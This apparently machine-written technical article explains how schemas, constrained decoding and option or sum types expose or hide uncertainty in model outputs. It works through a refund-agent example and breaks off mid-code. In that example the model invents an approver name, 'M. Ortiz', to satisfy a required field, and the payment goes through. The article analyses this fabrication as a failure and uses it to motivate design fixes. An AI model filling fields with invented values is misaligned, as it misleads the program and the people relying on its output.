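# Making uncertainty explicit in AI outputs through typed and structured interfaces

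## What a typed interface between a model and a program does

A typed interface between a language model and a program specifies the kinds of value the model may return and the checks the program runs on those values before using them. Programmers have long used such interfaces between pieces of code. They matter for language models because software now often acts on a model's output without a person reading it first. A model produces guesses and well-founded answers by the same process, and usually in the same form, so the program cannot easily tell them apart. Type systems, the parts of programming languages that sort values into kinds and check how code uses them, contain several tools that might help.

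### From text to action

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a manual page for the company's Claude models. Instead, it outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function and supplies the arguments, and ordinary code carries out the request. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and run actions over several steps.

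A developer describes each available function in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, their types and their allowed values. The program sends the schema to the model along with the user's message. The model replies with a function name and arguments, typically in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields. The program parses the reply, turning a string of characters into fields that code can refer to by name, and calls the function with those fields. It then sends the function's result back to the model, which either requests another call or writes a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this cycle in five steps, and its sample code has a single line of parsing between the model's text and the function call.

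A downstream action is anything a program does because of a model's output, such as making a payment, writing a file, or sending a message to another agent. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) promotes the last of these uses, in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's formatted input. Any doubt the first model might have expressed in prose can be lost in that transfer.

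### A refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle support tickets. (Refunds are a realistic case: OpenAI's guide lists them among the things a developer might let a model do.) A ticket comes in:

> Order 48213 came with a cracked lid. This is the second time. I want my money back.

The program can pay a refund only after the model fills in four fields: the order number, the amount, the customer's mood and the name of the employee who approved the refund. The model copies the order number from the ticket. For the amount, it calls a lookup function and copies the price it returns, $84. It picks "angry" based on the message's tone. Nothing in the ticket or the shop's records names an approver, but the schema requires text in that field, so the model writes a plausible name.

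```
{ "order_id": "48213", "amount": 84, "mood": "angry", "approved_by": "M. Ortiz" }
```

The program parses this and makes the call:

```
issue_refund("48213", 84, "M. Ortiz")
```

The 84 came from a database, but the model made up the name. The payment function receives both as arguments of the right type. A programmer could not write a test inside the function to tell them apart, because the model's output did not include where each value came from.

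Anthropic's manual *Tool use with Claude* gives a real example of this, using a weather function that requires a location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", the model may call the function with "New York, NY" and Fahrenheit, though the user mentioned neither. The call has the same form it would have if the user had typed the city. Anthropic says its Opus models are much more likely to notice the missing information and ask for it, while its Sonnet models are more likely to infer a value, though neither behavior is guaranteed. A better model therefore guesses less often, but its remaining guesses are no easier to spot.

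Developers can avoid some of this trouble through design. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already has. For example, if the customer chose the order from a menu, the refund function should have no order-number parameter, and code should supply the number. The shop could also have code read the price and fill in the amount. Code can't supply the mood, because it exists only as somebody's reading of the ticket. It can supply the approver's name only if the shop keeps a record of approvals and someone connects that record to the payment function.

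### Well formed, supported, true

An output is well formed, or schema-valid, if it fits its schema. It is supported if evidence available to the agent, such as the ticket or a database record, backs it up. It is true if it matches the facts. Every field in the refund output is well formed, but the last field is neither supported nor true.

| Field | Where the value came from | Well formed | Supported | True |
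|---|---|---|---|---|
| order_id: "48213" | the ticket | yes | yes | yes |
| amount: 84 | the order database | yes | yes | yes |
| mood: "angry" | the tone of the ticket | yes | to a degree | arguable |
| approved_by: "M. Ortiz" | nothing | yes | no | no |

A value can also be supported but false, or true but unsupported. If the customer misread the label and the order was really 48231, then "48213" is well formed and supported by the ticket, but false. If Ortiz did approve the refund over the phone and made no note of it, the invented name would be correct only by luck, and a program that paid the refund because of it would also be right only by luck. Software can mostly check form and support. It can usually check truth only against some record, and records contain errors.

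Vendors promise the form of an output, but not that its content is correct. Google's *Structured outputs* promises syntactically correct JSON but tells developers to validate the values, and warns of "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". An output with the right form but wrong content is a semantic error. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* also says that outputs that fit the schema can contain mistakes. It adds that a schema can cause them, because the model always tries to fit the format and may invent content when the input has nothing to do with the schema. The promise about form has exceptions too, since a safety refusal or a reply that hits the length limit may not match the schema.

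OpenAI's strict mode, which makes a tool call follow its schema, worsens the problem in the refund case because developers must mark every field as required. They can still allow a field to be null, meaning "no value". If the shop had done this for the approver field, the model could at least have filled it in truthfully.

### The vocabulary of types

A *type* is a set of legal values together with the operations that make sense on them. Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, present types as a way for programmers to state which values an operation accepts, so that a large class of errors comes to light before the program runs. For the payment function the statement might read:

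```
issue_refund(order: Text, amount: Int, approver: Text)
```

*Static checking* examines the source code before it runs, and its result applies to every future run. *Runtime checking* happens during a run and tests only the current value. The first line below shows a static error, and the second shows a runtime test of one model reply.

```
issue_refund("48213", "eighty-four", "M. Ortiz")   // the compiler refuses this line
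if not is_integer(reply["amount"]) then stop       // tests this reply only
```

A *sum type* consists of several named alternatives, each with its own data. Programmers in the language Rust call it an enum, and The Rust Book's *Defining an Enum* explains it as a way of saying that a value is one of a possible set. An approval at the shop might come from an employee or from a standing rule, or there might be none:

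```
Approval = ByEmployee(name: Text) | ByRule(number: Int) | NotApproved
```

If the interface used separate fields instead of the sum type, a model could return an employee's name along with a flag indicating that nobody had approved. OpenAI also advises against tool schemas that allow such contradictions. In its example, a light-switch function with one parameter for "on" and another for "off" allows a call that sets both.

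The *option type* is the simplest useful sum type. Its values are either "some value of type T" or "nothing". Rust's *Option* documentation gives the example of a division function that returns None when the divisor is zero, where an ordinary division would crash the program.

```
approved_by : Option<Text>   // Some("M. Ortiz") or None
```

*Exhaustive case analysis* is the requirement that code handle each alternative of such a type. Alexis King's essay *Parse, don’t validate* (2019) illustrates it with a function in the language Haskell that returns the first element of a list. The compiler warns that the function has no case for the empty list. In the refund program, the corresponding warning would appear if a programmer left out the second branch here:

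```
match approved_by { Some(name) => check(name);  None => ask_a_person() }
```

*Totality* is a stronger property. The Idris tutorial *Theorem Proving* describes a total function as one that has a result for every possible input and always terminates. Idris is a programming language that checks for this property. A function that handles every case is still not total if it loops forever in one of them. Totality is unrelated to the quality of the results, so a function that approved every refund would be total.

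```
decide : Ticket -> Decision   // some decision for every ticket, and no endless loop
```

A *refinement type* is a type with a logical condition attached. Jhala and Vazou, who trace the name to a 1991 paper by Freeman and Pfenning, motivate it with dates. An ordinary type system can ensure that the day, month and year are all integers, yet it will accept the 31st of February. If the shop never refunds more than 200 dollars without a manager, the amount could have this type:

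```
amount : Int{v : 0 < v and v <= 200}
```

The checker must then prove that the condition holds wherever code passes an amount. It accepts a number that earlier code has limited to the range 1 to 84, because every such number also lies between 1 and 200. It rejects an arbitrary integer unless the code first tests that the integer meets the condition. A refund of 83 dollars would also satisfy the condition, even though the correct amount is 84.

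An *abstract type* has a hidden constructor, so only a few trusted functions can create its values. King recommends them for conditions that are awkward to express in the structure of the data, such as a requirement that an integer fall within a certain range.

```
find_approval : OrderId -> Option<VerifiedApproval>   // the only source of VerifiedApproval
```

If `issue_refund` requires a `VerifiedApproval` as its third argument, it no longer accepts the text "M. Ortiz", however plausible that text looks. `find_approval` returns a verified value, meaning one whose type shows only that it passed a particular check. If a clerk logged the approval against the wrong order, `find_approval` still returns it.

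### Why the model stays outside

None of these tools applies to the model. A static checker works on source code, and a language model is a large array of numbers whose output depends on the prompt and, in most settings, on chance. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) bases its verification scheme on this division. A "skill" is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Program analysis can work out from a script's source what effects it might have on files or the network, but on the model's side, Metere writes, "no language-level analyser yields anything useful". The scheme therefore describes only the tool call, not what happens inside the model. Its single assumption is that the program can intercept every call before it takes effect.

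The model's text arrives at run time as a string, and static guarantees about the refund code begin only after a runtime test has turned that string into typed values. It is easy to leave the test out without noticing. One of OpenAI's TypeScript examples parses the reply and then declares the result to be of type `Solution`. That declaration is a cast, a form of bypass, so TypeScript does not check the value when the program runs. According to a comment in the example, the code is type-safe as long as the schema and the TypeScript type match exactly, and OpenAI recommends library support that keeps them matched. Google's JavaScript samples pass the parsed reply through a checking function built from the schema, which raises an error if a field does not fit. The two programs look similar, but only Google's will stop if the schema and the type no longer match.

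King's essay is about this boundary, though it predates the use of language models as components. King describes a parser as taking less structured input and either returning more structured output or failing. A validator may perform the same test but return nothing. The approver is then still plain text, and any function that accepts it will also accept text that was never validated. A parser instead produces a new value with a narrower type, which the payment function can require. King also argues for parsing the whole input before acting on any of it. A program that checks fields as it reaches them might pay out 84 dollars before reaching a malformed approver field, and a payment is harder to reverse than a database entry.

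The boundary can move when the model writes code. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent submit short programs in the language Scala, and a compiler checks each one before it runs. Their trusted base, the set of components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, includes the compiler, a library and the runtime. The cloud-hosted model that powers the agent is untrusted, as are the code it submits and any outside content it reads. Static checking covers more here, because the compiler can reject a program that would send a classified file over the network. But if the approver is declared as text, the compiler would still accept a program containing the line `issue_refund("48213", 84, "M. Ortiz")`, because `"M. Ortiz"` is text.

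### Where the proposals differ

Proposals for improving the interface between a model and a program add different things to it. Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation by blocking tokens that would break it. Some designers want "unknown" to have its own type, so that code must handle missing answers, and others attach checkable conditions to values and actions. A stricter proposal lets only functions that have consulted recorded evidence create a verified value. Work on information flow instead gives unverified data a label that follows it through the program. One objection to all of these proposals is that a type tag discards the uncertainty that matters. A model can return `Some("angry")` whether it assigns a 55 or a 95 percent probability to the customer being angry, so on this view the program should receive that probability.

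Much of the disagreement depends on the evidence on three questions. The first is whether output that fits a schema tends to be correct, or whether enforcing the format leaves accuracy unchanged or even lowers it. The second is whether models return "unknown" when the schema allows it, since an option type does little good if the model always fills it with a guess. The third is whether an action that passes its checks is what the people who wrote the checks wanted.

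## The case for enforcing the format during generation

Because constrained decoding blocks schema-breaking tokens as the model writes, the model cannot produce a malformed reply, and a whole class of failures disappears.

Without enforcement during generation, a developer asks for JSON in the prompt, parses the reply, and asks again if parsing fails. Each retry takes time and money, and the number of retries has no upper limit. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for database test scripts that followed a fixed grammar, and only 2 of 500 samples followed it.

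Few applications need a format that demanding, but models also make mistakes in ordinary JSON often enough to matter. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, the models gave schema-valid output on 78.6 to 100 percent of the tasks. With it, all five reached 100 percent. Two of the models had written receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number, and they wrote the number once the engine blocked the opening quotation mark.

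Large models have trouble with large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of late 2025 on a 369-field schema for company financial reports, using a prompt and default API settings. None returned any valid output. Some failures on long outputs occur because the reply reaches its length limit, which blocking invalid tokens can't prevent.

The second argument is that a schema gives uncertainty a fixed place. In prose, a model might write "the customer seems annoyed, though it's hard to say", and code has no reliable way to find the doubt in that sentence. A schema can reserve a value for it:

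```
mood : "frustrated" | "neutral" | "satisfied" | "cannot tell"
```

Constrained decoding forces the model to fill this field with one of the four values. It can't write "unclear" in one reply and "N/A" in the next, so the program can test for doubt with a single comparison.

### Masking, step by step

At each step of generation, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler then uses the probabilities to pick the next token. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the sampler picks. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) describe the five-step version they built into Outlines, an open-source library.

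1. Compile the schema into a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. In some states, the accepting ones, the text may end.
2. Find the tokens allowed in the current state. A token is allowed if reading its characters leads to a state from which an accepting state is still within reach.
3. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
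4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalization.
5. Sample a token, move the automaton to its new state, and return to step 2 until the model ends the text.

The list of zeros and ones that steps 2 and 3 apply to the vocabulary is a mask. If p is the model's own probability for a token x and q is the probability after masking, then:

```
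q(x | text so far) = p(x | text so far) / Z    if x is allowed
                   = 0                         otherwise

Z = the sum of p(t | text so far) over all allowed tokens t
```

Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the model picks ".2", the number has its decimal point, so the mask then also blocks "." and ".2", leaving "42" and "1".

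A naive program would test every token in the vocabulary at each step, 50,257 for GPT-2 and about 128,000 for Llama 3.1. Outlines does this work in advance. For each token, it finds every state from which the automaton can read that token's characters, and it lists the token under those states in an index. During generation, the program only looks up the current state, which takes an amount of time that on average doesn't grow with the vocabulary. The index takes up memory, around 50 MB for a version of the Python grammar.

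### Brackets and badly placed token boundaries

A finite automaton can't handle unlimited nesting. After `[[["a"`, for example, three closing brackets must eventually follow. To enforce that, the automaton would need a separate state for each number of open brackets, and JSON sets no limit on depth. A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack. It adds an entry when a bracket or brace opens and removes the entry when the matching one closes, so the stack records what remains open and in which order. A schema with a fixed maximum depth doesn't need a stack, and some engines convert such schemas into regular expressions.

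The stack can grow to any length, so an engine can't prepare a mask for every possible stack. Tokens make this harder because their boundaries don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. In an example from Willard and Louf, a model is writing a Python function called `foo` and has so far produced `def f`. A conventional parser would treat "f" as the finished name, but the next token is "oo(", which completes the name and opens the parameter list. Similarly, in JSON, a token containing a quotation mark and a closing brace ends a string and then an object, and it is valid only if the object already has all its required fields.

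*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) presents an engine of the same name, built around a pushdown automaton, that sorts tokens by whether checking them requires the automaton's full stack. If a token stays within the current grammar rule or opens a new rule inside it, the top entry of the stack is enough, so the engine decides the token's validity in advance. If a token finishes the current rule and runs on into the surrounding one, the engine must check the full stack during generation. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary, only 1,134 tokens, less than 1 percent of the vocabulary, fall into this second group. Dong and colleagues cut that number to 120 by working out beforehand which characters can follow the end of each rule.

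These preparations and a simpler automaton reduced the time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, enforcing the format raised the time per output token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

| Measurement | Outlines | XGrammar | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compile a schema | 2.0–4.9 seconds on average, 19.5 at worst | 4–8 milliseconds | Chavan |
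| Slowdown in generation | 9–13% on four of five models | under 4% | Chavan |
| Time per output token, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 milliseconds | 6.8 milliseconds | Dong and colleagues |

Compilation time matters most for agents, because their available tools may change from one request to the next. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes a method that makes preprocessing 17.71 times faster than existing approaches. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that lets a model switch between structures within one reply when it writes a particular tag, as it does when it starts a tool call. The engine also reuses compiled parts that different schemas share, and compiles more than six times faster than earlier engines. Speed is therefore no longer a serious objection to constrained decoding.

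### What vendors guarantee and what they reject

OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new model followed complex schemas 100 percent of the time in OpenAI's own test, while an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, since OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complicated schemas. Anthropic released a public beta in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Its current manual, *Structured outputs*, attributes the guarantee to constrained decoding, and its *Strict tool use* describes the same guarantee for the arguments of tool calls.

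These promises cover only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. The two companies draw the line in different places:

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas that refer to themselves | accepts | rejects |
| Minimum and maximum for a number | accepts | rejects |
| Limits on the length of a list | accepts | accepts only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Text patterns | accepts | accepts simple ones |
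| Optional fields | rejects, but allows null | accepts |
| Extra fields that the schema does not name | rejects | rejects |

OpenAI also limits a schema to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting, and it doesn't support number ranges or text patterns on fine-tuned models. The top level must be an object, not a choice between alternatives, so a developer must put a sum type inside a field.

With OpenAI, a developer can put the shop's 200-dollar refund limit in the schema, and the model can't produce 250. Anthropic's API returns an error if the schema contains a maximum. The company's programming libraries can remove the limit before sending the schema, and the developer's code can check the amount in the reply. But this check can only reject a bad value, so the program must again stop or retry.

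Anthropic lists an exception in which its models may change the capitalization of a value from a fixed list, typically the first letter of a word after a space. The reply still completes without an error. If the schema's value is "cannot tell" and the model returns "cannot Tell", a program that compares the two strings exactly will not recognize that the model was uncertain. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values.

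Open-source engines also vary. Geng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, JSONSchemaBench, tested six constrained-decoding frameworks on a large set of real-world schemas. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the results showed that the frameworks differ substantially in coverage and reliability. Chavan's newer comparison found no difference in validity between Outlines and XGrammar, but it used only 14 hand-written schemas, which are less likely to reveal gaps in coverage. A developer who changes engines therefore needs to check that the new one enforces every part of the schema.

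### Masks from a type checker

When the output is program code, a grammar can ensure that the code parses but not that it compiles. Mündler and colleagues proposed type-constrained decoding in 2025, in which the mask comes from a type checker. Suppose a model is writing TypeScript and has produced this much:

```
const total: number = order.
```

Suppose too that an order has a numeric field `price` and a text field `id`. The checker can block any field name that doesn't exist, such as `prize`. It can't block `id` for having the wrong type, because the line could still continue as `order.id.length`, which is a number. It can block a semicolon right after `order.id`, since ending there would assign text to a numeric variable. So at each step the checker has to determine whether some continuation could still reach the required type. This requires searching the available fields and operations,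 whereas a grammar would need only a lookup.

The benefit depends on the constraint and the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when the constraint matched the target well, the small model Gemma-2-2B gained more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. This fits the idea that a constraint prevents errors that a stronger model makes less often.

### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

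Masking also changes which valid output the model is likely to produce, because it allows any token that could still lead to a valid output, even if the model would almost never have continued validly from there.

Suppose a refund schema allows two decisions, "refund_refused" and "pay_in_full". Without enforcement, the model would probably write "refund_approved", which the schema doesn't allow.

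| First token | Probability | Next token, without a mask |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.90 | "_approved" 0.99, "_refused" 0.01 |
| "pay" | 0.10 | "_in_full" 1.00 |

The mask allows "refund" because one of the permitted values begins that way. It then blocks "_approved", leaving only "_refused", so the masked model refuses the refund 90 percent of the time. Without a mask, the model would write "refund_refused" with probability 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "pay_in_full" with probability 0.10. If the program kept only those two outputs and preserved their ratio, the model would refuse about 8 percent of the time and pay about 92 percent, so token-by-token masking has reversed the decision.

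Kanghee Park and colleagues named the goal of avoiding this distortion grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. The target is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones:

```
target(w) = P(w) / (the sum of P over all valid outputs)    for each valid output w
```

To sample from the target one token at a time, the program must weight each allowed token by a second factor:

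```
masking:  q(x) is proportional to p(x)
target:   q(x) is proportional to p(x) × F(x)

F(x) = the probability that the model, continuing after x without a mask,
       would end with a valid output
```

In the refund example, F is 0.01 for "refund" and 1 for "pay", which gives the 8 and 92 percent. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a purely mathematical example. Its grammar accepts the string 00000 and all sixteen five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1, and its model treats every digit as a coin flip. Each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

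Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking matches the target at a given step only if F is the same for every allowed token. They also prove that computing F exactly is #P-hard for grammars in general, meaning no efficient method is known. They measured the distortion with Qwen3-8B on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

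Those distortions are large, but their size depends on how often the model would have broken the format without masking. If a model follows the schema 99 times in 100 unaided, masking can change the outcome of at most about one run in 100. Training on schemas, as OpenAI does, should therefore reduce the bias as well as the error rate, and so should the format instructions that Anthropic adds to each request that uses a schema.

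Park and colleagues' own remedy, the ASAp algorithm, starts with F equal to 1 for every token, which is plain masking. After each sample, it lowers F for the beginnings that turned out to lead to invalid text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares this to drawing without replacement and notes that the algorithm must discover each error before it can exclude it. This takes very long when there are many errors. In the database test, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than those from plain masking. With a full grammar for database queries, Özgü and colleagues waited about 84 minutes for a single sample.

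Later methods avoid learning F by trial and error for every request. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked sample, cut it at a random point, and generate a new ending under the mask. They accept the new version with this probability:

```
min( 1,  P(new) × g(old | new)  /  ( P(old) × g(new | old) ) )

g(a | b) = the probability of proposing a when the current version is b
```

The sum over all valid outputs, which is infeasible to compute, cancels out of this fraction. Repeating the step brings the samples steadily closer to the target, though each repetition requires another partial generation.

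Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict F from the parser's current state and the candidate token. Training uses 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar, and fitting takes at most five minutes. The simpler of their two main versions came closer to the target than masking did on 12 of 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. It averaged 2.5 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Their second test covered only four database queries, and masking was the best method on one of them.

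The third approach is to train the language model itself to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with a 1-billion-parameter model, which then needs only one pass per output. On two benchmark tasks, the trained model scored higher than correction methods that draw ten samples. On one of the tasks, none of the sampling methods did meaningfully better than taking the most probable allowed token at each step, and the most elaborate did clearly worse. Bringing the samples closer to the model's own distribution doesn't improve the answers if that distribution is poor.

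### Doubt removed, guess kept

Even a perfect grammar-aligned sampler can return only what the schema allows. Suppose a ticket reads "Order 48213 arrived today", and the shop's schema lists three moods but has no "cannot tell" option. The numbers below are invented, and each mood counts as one token.

| Mood | Model's own probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot tell" | 0.90 | blocked |
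| "frustrated" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "neutral" | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "satisfied" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The three remaining probabilities add up to 0.10, so renormalization multiplies each by ten and keeps their ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. The output now contains the model's guess without its doubt. The program receives "frustrated" more often than not, and if it uses the probability after masking as a measure of confidence, it gets 60 percent instead of the model's original 6 percent. Grammar-aligned decoding wouldn't help if the model is equally likely to finish the JSON correctly after each mood, because F is then the same for all three and masking already matches the target.

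In an example from their paper, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, an early and weak model, for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without a constraint, the model produced "about 1895 in Mille Medad, near Paris". When they limited the output to a year beginning with 19, it produced 1952. The correct year is 1928, so both answers are wrong, but a reader has reasons to distrust the first, while the second looks like any other year in a database.

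Z in the masking formula is the share of the model's probability that remains after the constraint is applied. In the mood example it is 0.10, so 90 percent of the probability was on answers that the schema forbids. An engine could calculate Z at each step with little extra computation and pass it to the program as a warning. The warning would be noisy, because Z is also low when the model would have started with a polite sentence before the JSON.

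A more direct remedy is to put "cannot tell" in the schema. All four values then keep their original probabilities, and the program receives "cannot tell" nine times in ten. Real models may not use such a value as often as they should. For input that doesn't suit the task, OpenAI similarly suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty fields or a set sentence. That works only if the schema allows these outputs, since the mask blocks anything the schema leaves out.

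## The case for giving "unknown" its own type

Adding "cannot tell" to a schema lets the model report doubt, but doesn't make the program act on it. Code that reads the mood field can pass "cannot tell" along like any other mood. Giving a missing answer its own type prevents this. If "no approver" has a different type from an approver's name, code that treats the two alike won't compile, so someone has to decide what happens to a refund without an approver before the shop handles its first ticket. That decision is then in the source code, where a colleague can read it and object. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Even if the model often fails to find an approver, an oversight can't turn an empty answer into a payment.

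### From null to the option type

Tony Hoare ran into the problem in 1965 while designing the types for references in the language ALGOL W. A reference is a value that points to other data. Hoare wanted the compiler to guarantee that every use of a reference was safe, but he also added null, a reference that points to nothing, and allowed it wherever an ordinary reference could go. In his 2009 talk *Null References*, he said he did this "simply because it was so easy to implement", and that the resulting errors and crashes had probably cost a billion dollars in forty years. The solution, which he had rejected in 1965, was to let programmers declare that a reference is never null.

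In ML, Haskell and Rust, an ordinary text value can't be missing. A value that might be missing has a separate type, called `option` in ML, `Maybe` in Haskell and `Option` in Rust. A result type also records why there is no value. In Rust, a `Result` is either `Ok` with a value or `Err` with an error.

*Treating Partiality in a Logic of Total Functions* (Müller and Slind, 1997) compares several ways to handle a function that has no answer for some inputs, using the analogy of a shoe shop that doesn't stock every size. If the function tags each result to show whether it is an answer, the customer leaves with or without shoes and knows whether they got any. If it uses a default value, the customer must hand over a pair of shoes when ordering and gets it back if the shop has nothing suitable. If the programmer leaves the missing cases unspecified, the customer always gets shoes, but they may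 not fit. The refund program behaved like this last shop when it received "M. Ortiz".

Müller and Slind point out that with a tag, the caller no longer needs to know which inputs the function can handle, because the result contains that information. This matters more the further a call is from the function's definition. It matters a great deal for a language model, because nobody can list in advance which tickets it will find the approver in.

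The refund example has three versions:

```
// nullable text, in a language that does not track null
issue_refund("48213", 84, reply.approved_by)   // compiles, even if approved_by is null

// option type
issue_refund("48213", 84, reply.approved_by)   // rejected: found Option<Text>, required Text

// sum type
Approver = Found(value: Text, source: Text)
         | NotInDocument
         | Ambiguous(candidates: List<Text>)

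match reply.approver {
  Found(name, source) => check_approval(name, source)
  NotInDocument       => ask_a_person("48213")
  Ambiguous(names)    => ask_which(names)
}
```

Some compilers now track null, which makes a nullable text work much like an option. The sum type can express more than either. Suppose the ticket includes a forwarded email that reads "Ortiz or Lindqvist signed off on this". With an option type, the model must either pick a name or return nothing, and the program loses information either way. `Ambiguous` keeps both names, so an employee only has to choose between them. A program that checks claims would need a further case for evidence that contradicts the claim. The `source` in `Found` is still text that the model wrote, so it gives the program a place to check but doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

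### What the compiler proves

Some languages check exhaustiveness more strictly than others. Haskell's compiler warns about a missing branch, while Agda, a programming language also used for writing proofs, rejects the function. According to Agda's *Coverage Checking*, a function usually needs one clause for each constructor, the name that builds an alternative, such as `NotInDocument`.

For the refund code, the check proves that there is a branch for whichever of the three values arrives. The branch can still be a bad one, and either of these lines would pass:

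```
NotInDocument => issue_refund("48213", 84, "unknown")
_             => issue_refund("48213", 84, "unknown")   // every case not listed above
```

The underscore is a catch-all, which Agda also accepts. It causes another problem when the type changes. If the shop later adds a case `Expired(name, date)` for approvals that are too old, code that names every case stops compiling until someone handles the new one. Code with a catch-all still compiles, and it pays even though the approval has expired. Most languages also have a way to skip the check, such as Rust's `unwrap`, which takes the value out of an option and crashes if there is none.

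The checker itself has to be trusted. *Formalization of Coverage Checking in Agda* (Takimoto, Moriguchi and Watanabe) proves that one widely known checking algorithm is correct and always terminates, but only for simple patterns.

Totality checking also establishes that the chosen branch finishes. Turner argued in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) that functional languages should require this, and developed the approach further in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). Under Turner's rules, an expression of type integer always produces an integer, whereas in most languages it does so only if its evaluation ends without an error. Turner requires every recursive call to work on a smaller part of the function's argument, so that the compiler can check this without asking the programmer for a proof. The simplest scheme in Agda's *Termination Checking* similarly allows a function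 whose argument is `suc n`, the number after n, to call itself on n.

The rule fits a common piece of agent code, the loop that asks the model again after a failure:

```
retry : Nat → Ticket → Outcome
retry zero    ticket = gaveUp
retry (suc n) ticket = ...   -- call the model; if that fails, retry n ticket
```

The number is a budget that shrinks by one with each attempt. Turner describes the same device, a "sledge-hammer approach", for any algorithm whose running time has a known upper bound. The termination check requires a budget that shrinks, and the coverage check requires a clause for a budget of zero, so together they force the programmer to write the `gaveUp` line. Agda can't check that the model's server ever replies, so the programmer has to assume it or add a time limit.

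A support agent that runs all day can still be total, even though it isn't supposed to terminate. Turner handles such programs with a separate kind of type for infinite data. The agent becomes a function from an endless stream of tickets to an endless stream of decisions, and the compiler checks that it always produces the next decision.

Wanting functions to be total isn't by itself a reason to use option types. Turner makes division total by setting 0/0 to 0. For a function that returns the first element of a list, Turner suggests either a sum type with a case for the empty list or an extra argument giving the value to return if the list is empty. Both make the function total, but with the extra argument the caller can't tell from the result that the list was empty.

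Neither check shows whether the model chose the right case. `Found("M. Ortiz", "ticket")` goes to the `Found` branch whether or not the ticket mentions Ortiz. Language models differ in this respect from the functions that tagged results were designed for. Müller and Slind's main example is a function that looks for replacements of variables that make two expressions identical. It returns either `Fail` or `Subst` with a list of replacements, and they report a proof that any list it returns is a correct solution of the most general kind. In the refund program, the same model produces both the tag and the name, and no proof covers either. Researchers have to measure how often models choose the empty case when they should.

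### What an agent call promises

A function's return type applies to every input. If a function that finds a ticket's approver has the type `Ticket -> Text`, it must return a name for every ticket, including tickets for refunds that nobody approved. A model could only do that by making up names, so the function should have the type `Ticket -> Option<Text>`, which lets it return no name. A type without `Option` suits tasks in which every input has an answer, such as counting the words in a ticket.

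Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built an agent system in Scala that makes developers choose this type for each call. The whole interface is one function:

```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

`T` stands for whatever type the surrounding program needs at that point. When the program reaches the call, LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables available there. The model replies with Scala code. The compiler checks that code as if a programmer had written it in that place, and runs it only if it produces a `T`. Otherwise the compiler's error messages go back to the model for another attempt, up to a set limit. The developer can ask for an approver in two ways:

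```
val a: String         = agent("Who approved the refund for this order?")
val b: Option[String] = agent("Who approved the refund for this order?")
```

In the first line, the model can't return `None`, and with Scala's null tracking on, it can't return null either. If the order has no approver, the model can write code that raises an exception, which Scala accepts in place of a value of any type, or it can return text such as "unknown" or an invented name. The second line gives the model a truthful answer to return. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples asks for a `Person` with a name, a field of work and an integer birth year, and the model fills it in correctly for Alan Turing. But the type has no way to show that a person's birth year was never recorded.

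A variant called `agentSafe` returns either `Success(value)` or `Failure(diagnostics)`, which looks like an option type but answers a different question. `Failure` means that the model never wrote code that compiled. It doesn't mean that the answer was missing, so a developer who wants to handle both needs `agentSafe[Option[String]]`, which has three outcomes:

```
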